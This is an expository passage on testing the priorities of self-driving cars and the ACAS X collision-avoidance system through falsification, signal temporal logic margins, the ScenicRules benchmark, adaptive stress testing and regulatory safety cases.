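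UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Collin and colleagues noted that an early draft called for acceptable planning but offered no method for specifying it. A developer can therefore choose its own ranking of priorities but has to defend it. Singapore's Technical Reference 68 is more specific. It says that traffic rules can conflict and advises developers to use a hierarchy of rules and violate them as little as possible.

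UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the car to avoid a collision when it can do so safely without causing another, which is close to the rule in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The UN's forum on vehicle rules prepared a broader regulation on automated driving for a vote in June 2026. The draft relies more on a safety case and an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety than on detailed rules for each manoeuvre.

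In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to travel safely, meaning to an acceptably safe standard, and legally, meaning with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. The government must publish safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025, it planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. The word "acceptably" leaves room for a car to break a minor rule to avoid a crash, but the Act does not specify which rules a car may break or when.

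These rules mostly let companies choose their own priorities but require them to justify the choice. That is reasonable while the technology is still changing, but it makes the quality of the review very important. A regulator who receives a thousand-page safety case could start by asking for the indifference point and a list of unranked rules, which together fit on one page.

### What these checks miss

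Engineers can check an objective on paper only if someone can read it. A network that learned to drive from recordings has a training loss, but the priorities it acquired are spread across millions of weights. Engineers can still show people the trajectories it produces, though this tests samples of its behaviour rather than the objective behind them.

Even a readable objective can pass every comparison researchers make and still fail on one they didn't think of. The average-speed reward in the merging task would probably rank ordinary merges sensibly, and a researcher would have to imagine a car that stays on the ramp before including one in a comparison. Falsification, an automated search for failures, can find some of these cases because it does not rely on a person to think of them.

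Other road users also react to the car, but in Helou and colleagues' scenes they followed fixed paths. The comparisons therefore could not show whether a manoeuvre that looks polite on video would tempt a pedestrian to step into the road. A table of unsafe commands can list that possibility but not how likely it is.

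## Testing an objective in simulation before deployment

In falsification, a search program runs the machine through a simulated scenario, measures how close it came to breaking a stated requirement, and uses the result to choose a harder scenario. Falsification can handle much larger systems than a mathematical proof can, because it doesn't have to examine every possibility. For the same reason, it generally can't prove that a system has no failures, as Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018).

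### How close a run came to failing

To guide the search, the program needs more than a pass or a fail. Two safe runs would otherwise look the same, even if the car missed a cyclist by ten metres in one and by ten centimetres in the other. Signal temporal logic (STL) supplies a number. An STL formula applies a condition to measurements that change over time, such as speed or distance. Its most useful operators are G, meaning "at every moment", and F, meaning "at some moment", each with a time window. A rule that the car must stay at least 2 metres from a cyclist for five seconds is

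G_[0,5] (d(t) ≥ 2)

where d(t) is the gap at time t.

Every formula has a margin, which researchers call its robustness. Chang and colleagues give the standard definition. For a single condition, the margin is the amount by which the measurement clears the limit. G takes the smallest margin in the window and F takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "not" reverses the sign. A positive result means the car kept the rule, and a negative one means it didn't.

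Here is a made-up run, measured once a second.

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap to cyclist (m) | 9.0 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Gap minus 2 m | 7.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The margin is the smallest number in the bottom row, 0.4 metres. If the cyclist sets off a little earlier and the smallest gap becomes 1.7 metres, the margin is −0.3 metres and the search has found a failure. Measuring once a second is not often enough in practice, because the gap could have dipped below 2 metres between the third and fourth seconds.

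Margins are harder to interpret when a formula combines several rules. If the car in this run also stayed 0.3 m/s below the speed limit, the margin for keeping both rules would be 0.3, the smaller of the two margins, which comes from the speed. If speed were measured in kilometres per hour, the speed margin would be 1.08, so the combined margin would be 0.4 and come from the gap. The search would then focus on reducing the car's gap to the cyclist instead of making the car speed.

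### Choosing the next scenario

The engineers also have to describe what may vary, which they can do in a programming language called Scenic. One short Scenic program can specify a junction, an oncoming car and a pedestrian, with ranges for their speeds and positions, and so cover many scenarios. A companion toolkit, VerifAI, picks values from those ranges, runs the simulator, calculates the margins and chooses new values.

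A realistic simulation can take a minute or more, so the choice of values matters. Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, divide each range into buckets, such as cyclist speeds of 3 to 4 m/s and 4 to 5 m/s. Each bucket j gets the score

Q_j = μ_j + √(2 ln t / T_j)

where μ_j is the share of the bucket's runs that ended in failure, T_j is the number of runs it has had, and t is the number of runs so far. The program draws the next value from the bucket with the highest score. After 100 runs, a bucket with 10 failures in 40 runs scores 0.25 + 0.48 = 0.73. A bucket with no failures in five runs scores 1.36, so the program tries that one next. This keeps the search from finding the same crash over and over.

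In half-hour tests on seven driving scenarios, the method found slightly fewer failures than one that concentrates on known trouble spots, but the failures it found were more varied. Variety is usually more useful for checking an objective, because fifty versions of one failure may all have the same cause.

### Searching for a wrong priority

A search on a single rule's margin is too broad for finding priority errors because it accepts any way of breaking that rule. If a lorry pushes the car into a barrier, engineers learn nothing from the crash about how the car ranks its rules. They need runs in which the car breaks a higher-priority rule while keeping a lower-priority one, because the car may have wrongly put the lower one first.

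STL can express this directly as "not the high rule, and the low rule". By the definitions above, its margin is

min(−margin of the high rule, margin of the low rule)

and the search tries to make it as large as possible. Take a car that must stay still for a school bus (the high rule) and leave the bus room to pull out (the low rule). In one run the car moves 1.2 metres and leaves 4 metres more room than the bus needs, so the score is min(1.2, 4) = 1.2. In another it moves 3 metres and still leaves the bus 2 metres short of room, which gives min(3, −2) = −2. The second car moved further, but the first run is much better evidence that the low rule outranked the high one.

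A high score is still only grounds for suspicion, because the car may have been unable to keep the higher-priority rule. Engineers can replay the scenario with the two rules swapped and see whether the car then stays still. Collin and colleagues suggest a similar check for their rulebooks, verifying that when the car breaks rules, it does so in a way that fits the order of priority.

Viswanadha and colleagues instead use a ranking to decide which failures are worse. Their program keeps a list of the worst failures, drops any that are less severe than a new one under the rulebook, and returns to the buckets that produced the failures on the list. They tested it on a car approaching a four-way junction with other vehicles. Five rules each required the centre of the car to stay at least 5 metres from the centre of one of those vehicles.

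With the rules fully or partly ranked, the search found runs that broke four of the five, and all five when it ran five simulations in parallel. Without a ranking, it found runs that broke three, or four in parallel. The team also merged the rules into a single requirement that failed only if the car broke all five. A different search method found no failures of that requirement, presumably because a run that broke four rules looked no more promising than one that broke none.

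The experiment shows that a ranking helps guide the search. It is less informative about priority errors, because the five rules were copies of one rule and their order was arbitrary. The rule was also crude, since two cars driving normally side by side in 3.5-metre lanes would break it.

### The ScenicRules benchmark

ScenicRules, which Chang and colleagues released in February 2026, tests driving software against a much more varied rulebook. Its 19 objectives cover the following subjects. (Vulnerable road users are people outside vehicles, such as pedestrians and cyclists.)

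| Subject | What the car should do | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Hit no vulnerable road user and no vehicle | 2 |
| Position | Stay on the drivable area, on the correct side, in its lane and near the lane's centre | 4 |
| Time to collision | Keep above a minimum time for vulnerable road users and for vehicles | 2 |
| Clearance | Keep its distance from vulnerable road users on and off the road, and from vehicles ahead, to the left and to the right | 5 |
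| Acknowledgement | Slow down enough when it is about to pass close to a vulnerable road user | 1 |
| Speed | Stay below the limit | 1 |
| Progress | Reach the target area | 1 |
| Comfort | Limit jerk, forward and backward acceleration, and sideways acceleration | 3 |

Each objective has a violation score. For collisions with people, the score is the sum of the kinetic energy the car loses and the energy the person gains. Some scores needed more than the standard signal temporal logic (STL) margin. For example, the area of the car that is off the road stops growing once the whole car has left the road, so the benchmark adds the square of the car's distance from the road.

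The objectives fall into seven groups, ranked by default from highest to lowest priority: rules critical to safety, staying on the correct part of the road, rules that make traffic safer and smoother, rules that make the car predictable to others, precautions against possible future risks, progress, and comfort. Users might move progress above staying on the correct part of the road for an ambulance on duty, or move precautions up for a car with weak brakes.

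Chang and colleagues compared the default order with the human judgements that Helou's team had collected, leaving out progress and comfort because of limits in the data. The default order matched the majority on 80.9% of pairs, compared with 78.4% for a version of Helou's own rulebook. Choosing the best order separately for each scene raised agreement to 86%, but the search for those orders used the human answers, so this figure is closer to an upper limit than a prediction. Agreement also depended on definitions, dropping by about two percentage points when the car counted as on the wrong side only if its centre had crossed over.

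#### Building the scenarios

The benchmark has 200 common scenarios and 27 near-accidents. A generator creates the common scenarios by combining manoeuvres and starting positions for the car and those around it. With up to three other road users, there are over a million combinations. The team used only those with two other vehicles, with or without a pedestrian, which left 1,616 and 3,232 combinations, and picked 100 from each set. It repeatedly added the combination least like those already chosen, until every remaining combination differed from a chosen one in at most two attributes.

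The near-accidents come from collision reports that companies file with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The team summarised each report in a paragraph, and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash turned the paragraph into a Scenic program in about 30 seconds. Most programs needed only small corrections by hand.

#### What failed

Chang and colleagues tested two existing drivers in the MetaDrive simulator: a rule-based planner that follows a given path and a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The falsifier tried 30 sets of values for each scenario.

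The results include an error value between 0 and 1, which is the total weight of the broken rules divided by the total weight of all the rules. A rule with m lower-ranked rules has a weight of 2^m. With four rules weighted 8, 4, 1 and 1, breaking the top rule and one of the bottom two gives 9/14, or 0.64. Breaking a rule always raises the error value more than breaking every rule below it, but the value ignores severity, so a crash at 5 km/h counts the same as one at 50 km/h.

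| Scenarios | Driver | Runs that broke a rule | Average error value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | Rule-based | 76.6% | 0.127 |
| Common, vehicles only | Learned | 96.9% | 0.134 |
| Common, with vulnerable road users | Rule-based | 86.4% | 0.124 |
| Common, with vulnerable road users | Learned | 97.7% | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | Rule-based | 99.3% | 0.470 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | Learned | 96.5% | 0.252 |
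| Near-accident, with vulnerable road users | Rule-based | 98.0% | 0.265 |
| Near-accident, with vulnerable road users | Learned | 92.7% | 0.105 |

The percentages include runs in which the car broke only a minor rule, so they are not crash rates. The learned driver broke every rule at least once. The rule-based driver did better in common traffic but worse in near-accidents, perhaps because a planner that follows a fixed path has few ways to escape.

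In one scenario, an oncoming vehicle turned left across the car's path at a junction, and small changes produced quite different failures. In one run the car failed to yield and hit the other vehicle. In another the car swerved and avoided the crash, but crossed to the wrong side and left the road. A single score would count both runs as failures, whereas the ranking shows that the first is much worse.

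These results are good evidence that the benchmark can find failures, although both drivers were simple and Chang and colleagues leave more advanced ones to future work. They are weaker evidence about priorities, because the drivers were not built to follow this rulebook. A driver that broke a high-priority rule may have lacked the ability to follow it.

### Adaptive stress testing and ACAS X

The developers of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, set and tested its objective over several years. ACAS X is the successor to TCAS, the system on both aircraft that collided at Überlingen. TCAS chooses its instructions using many hand-written rules. ACAS X uses a table that lists the expected penalty for each possible instruction in each situation, and it issues the instruction with the lowest penalty.

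#### Setting the costs

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the costs behind the table. A near mid-air collision, in which aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, has a large cost. Alerting the pilots, reversing an instruction, and demanding a faster climb or descent each have a small cost. Alerts need a cost because a system that alerted constantly could be perfectly safe, but pilots couldn't work with it, as a speaker quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation pointed out.

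As with a braking threshold, an alert is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk enough to outweigh its drawbacks, but the calculation also includes the option of waiting. When another aircraft is at almost the same altitude, the table may delay an alert until it is clearer which aircraft will end up above the other. The delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS.

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how the team adjusted the penalties over 15 months and nine rounds. The first version issued nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one simulated encounter it reversed its instruction ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite, which turned a weight into a hard constraint. Early versions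 also told pilots to climb or descend too often, so the team raised the general penalty for alerts and added a penalty for instructions that differed sharply from what the aircraft was already doing.

By the ninth round, ACAS X had a simulated collision risk 59% lower than that of TCAS, with about two-thirds fewer reversals and 28% fewer disruptive alerts. The team got these results by running large sets of encounters and examining hundreds of them individually. However, the infinite penalty on a second reversal means the system can't reverse again if the other aircraft makes a second unexpected move.

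#### Searching for likely failures

Lee and colleagues later tested prototypes with adaptive stress testing, which looks for the most likely route to a failure. Ordinary falsification can waste effort on very unlikely events, because almost any vehicle will crash if the others behave badly enough. In adaptive stress testing, the search program gains points for causing a near-collision and otherwise loses points according to how far apart the aircraft stayed. Its score also includes the logarithm of the probability of what happened at each step.

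Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. A near-collision that requires three pilot actions, each with a probability of 0.1, scores −6.9 for likelihood. One that requires a single action with a probability of 0.0001 scores −9.2, so the program favours the three-action near-collision. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that for ACAS X the program controls only the seeds of the simulator's random-number generators, so it can test software whose inner workings the testers can't see.

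The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. The program chose the pilots' actions to cause near-collisions, so these are not failure rates. In several cases, the aircraft swapped altitudes during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the other aircraft was above when the pilot began to climb. In others, an aircraft flying level suddenly climbed or descended towards another.

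Having ACAS X alert earlier could reduce the danger from sudden manoeuvres, which Lee and colleagues consider extremely rare, but pilots would then get more alerts in ordinary flights. The search could not settle that trade-off, but it gave the designers specific cases to weigh. They received the results to guide development and assess the remaining risk, though the cost changes that Holland and colleagues describe came from the earlier tuning.

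### Features that fail together

One of the three-aircraft failures came from the messages that each pair of aircraft exchanges to coordinate manoeuvres, not from the costs. With three aircraft, one can receive contradictory messages from the other two, and it then stays level while they go around it. The search found encounters in which all three received contradictory messages, so none gained vertical separation. The developers of TCAS and ACAS X already knew of the problem and were working on it.

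Engineers call this a feature interaction. Each exchange between two aircraft was correct by itself, and the failure appeared only when all three happened at once. Driver-assistance systems can have the same weakness. Suppose cruise control requests an acceleration of 1 m/s² every 20 milliseconds, pedestrian protection requests braking at 6 m/s² every 100 milliseconds, and the car follows the most recent command. The car then brakes for about 20 of every 100 milliseconds and accelerates for the rest, so its average deceleration is only 0.4 m/s². Each feature would pass a test with the other switched off.

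To find such failures, testers can record each feature's command and the command the car finally obeys. They then search for runs in which the final command breaks a requirement that an overruled command would have met. This distinguishes a bad rule for choosing between features from a faulty feature. In the example, always choosing the hardest braking command would fix the fault, but testers would have to check that rule too, since hard braking can cause a rear-end collision.

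The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten features make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and the aircraft case shows that testing pairs isn't enough. Engineers can reduce the work by starting with features that control the same thing, such as the brakes.

### Retesting after an upstream change

In Waymo's school-bus fault, a new prediction method exposed a problem with a priority ranking that had caused no trouble before. Engineers should therefore retest every priority after any change to perception or prediction, even priorities that seem unrelated to the change.

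When one component changes, the whole system still needs testing in simulation, even if the component has been tested alone. *A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation* (2021) uses Scenic and VerifAI to find scenarios in which a prediction model performs badly. This is useful, but a new model can be more accurate overall and still make a rare mistake that exposes a bad ranking of objectives.

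Lee and colleagues developed differential stress testing, which is suited to comparing versions of a system. It runs two systems side by side from the same random seeds and rewards the search when one fails and the other doesn't. They used it to compare ACAS X with TCAS. From 2,700 starting encounters, the search returned 27,000 flight paths, 28 of which had a near-collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS. A search for the reverse found 39 with TCAS but not with ACAS X. Some of the 28 occurred because ACAS X waits longer before alerting, which is also how it avoids unnecessary alerts. A system that is safer overall can still be worse in particular situations, which an average would hide.

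Differential testing can't find faults that both versions share, such as a bad ranking that neither version's predictions trigger. Engineers can look for these faults by feeding the planner false predictions. In the school bus case, they would set the prediction to "the car is in the way" while the bus has its lights flashing, and see whether the car moves. This takes one short test and doesn't require knowing what the next prediction model will get wrong.

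The main argument against retesting everything is the computing time it takes. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) says that having to repeat the simulations after every update makes ACAS X difficult to tune. One remedy is a surrogate model, which estimates the results with less computation so that engineers run the full simulation less often. For cars, the time needed can be modest. ScenicRules needs about 20 seconds per run, so its 6,810 runs for one driver take about 38 hours on one simulator. Based on the speed-ups that Viswanadha and colleagues measured, running five simulators in parallel would cut this to between 8 and 14 hours, which is reasonable for a release that will go to thousands of cars.

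Road-test results also lose some of their value when the vehicle changes. Collin and colleagues warn that altering it late in validation may invalidate statistical conclusions from the miles already driven. A company that updates its software every few weeks therefore has to rely more on tests it can repeat.

### Limits of simulated testing

#### Realism

Katz and colleagues' 2025 review describes how ACAS X performed outside the simulator. During development of the version for large aircraft, the team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests. It used the data to correct and validate its simulation tools, and found several performance problems. Nine months of evaluation across the United States then showed that the traffic alerts and the tracking software needed further changes. The simulations had missed these problems even though their encounter models already drew on nine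 months of radar records.

The scripted flights could not show whether the simulated near-collisions would happen in reality, because the aircraft had to stay safely apart. Lee and colleagues' simulator probably overestimated the risk in one respect, because it left out the early warnings that make pilots aware of nearby traffic. It underestimated the risk in other respects, because its sensors had no noise and its pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay.

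ScenicRules' 2026 results come entirely from the MetaDrive driving simulator, so they don't show how many of the failures would recur on a test track. To find out, engineers would have to replay a sample of the failures on a track with dummies and soft targets. They would also have to replay a sample of the passes, which matter more for a decision to deploy. If 5% of the passes became failures on the track, a car that passed 1,000 scenarios in simulation could be expected to fail about 50 of them there.

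#### Coverage

When a search finds no failures, engineers can't easily say how safe the system is. If 30 randomly chosen runs all pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, at the usual 95% confidence. That calculation doesn't apply to falsifiers, because they don't choose their runs at random. Katz and colleagues note that if the chance of a near-collision is one in a billion per encounter, plain random simulation would need billions of encounters. Testers can reduce that number by simulating dangerous encounters more often and correcting the estimate afterwards, but they have to know roughly which encounters are dangerous.

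A search also covers only what its designers included. An early version of ACAS X had 38% more alerts than TCAS during approaches to parallel runways, because the model used to build its table did not include such approaches. The developers later made a separate table for them. ScenicRules covers all the manoeuvres and positions its generator supports, but for common scenarios the generator supports only cars and pedestrians, not school buses or road crews.

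#### Missing and mistaken requirements

Falsification can only find violations of the rules it is given. None of the 19 objectives in ScenicRules refers to traffic lights, school buses or directions from police, so a car could run a red light on an empty road and still satisfy all 19. Crash reports and traffic law are good places to look for missing rules.

A fault is hardest to find when the test shares it with the car. Suppose engineers copy the planner's ranking of priorities into the test, and that ranking puts clearing the way above staying stopped for a school bus. A car that drives off past the children would then score better than one that waits, and running more simulations would not reveal the mistake. The same problem arises when a team tunes its software to a benchmark that has a loophole.

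The people who write the test should therefore start from the harm to be prevented, not from the planner's objectives. Collin and colleagues recommend rules that an outside observer could check from the car's actions, without relying on its software's estimates of the situation. ACAS X also had outside scrutiny. Regulators, manufacturers, pilots and air traffic controllers all helped set its standards, and outside groups often ran their own evaluations. A car company that writes both its planner's objectives and its tests has no such scrutiny unless it invites it.
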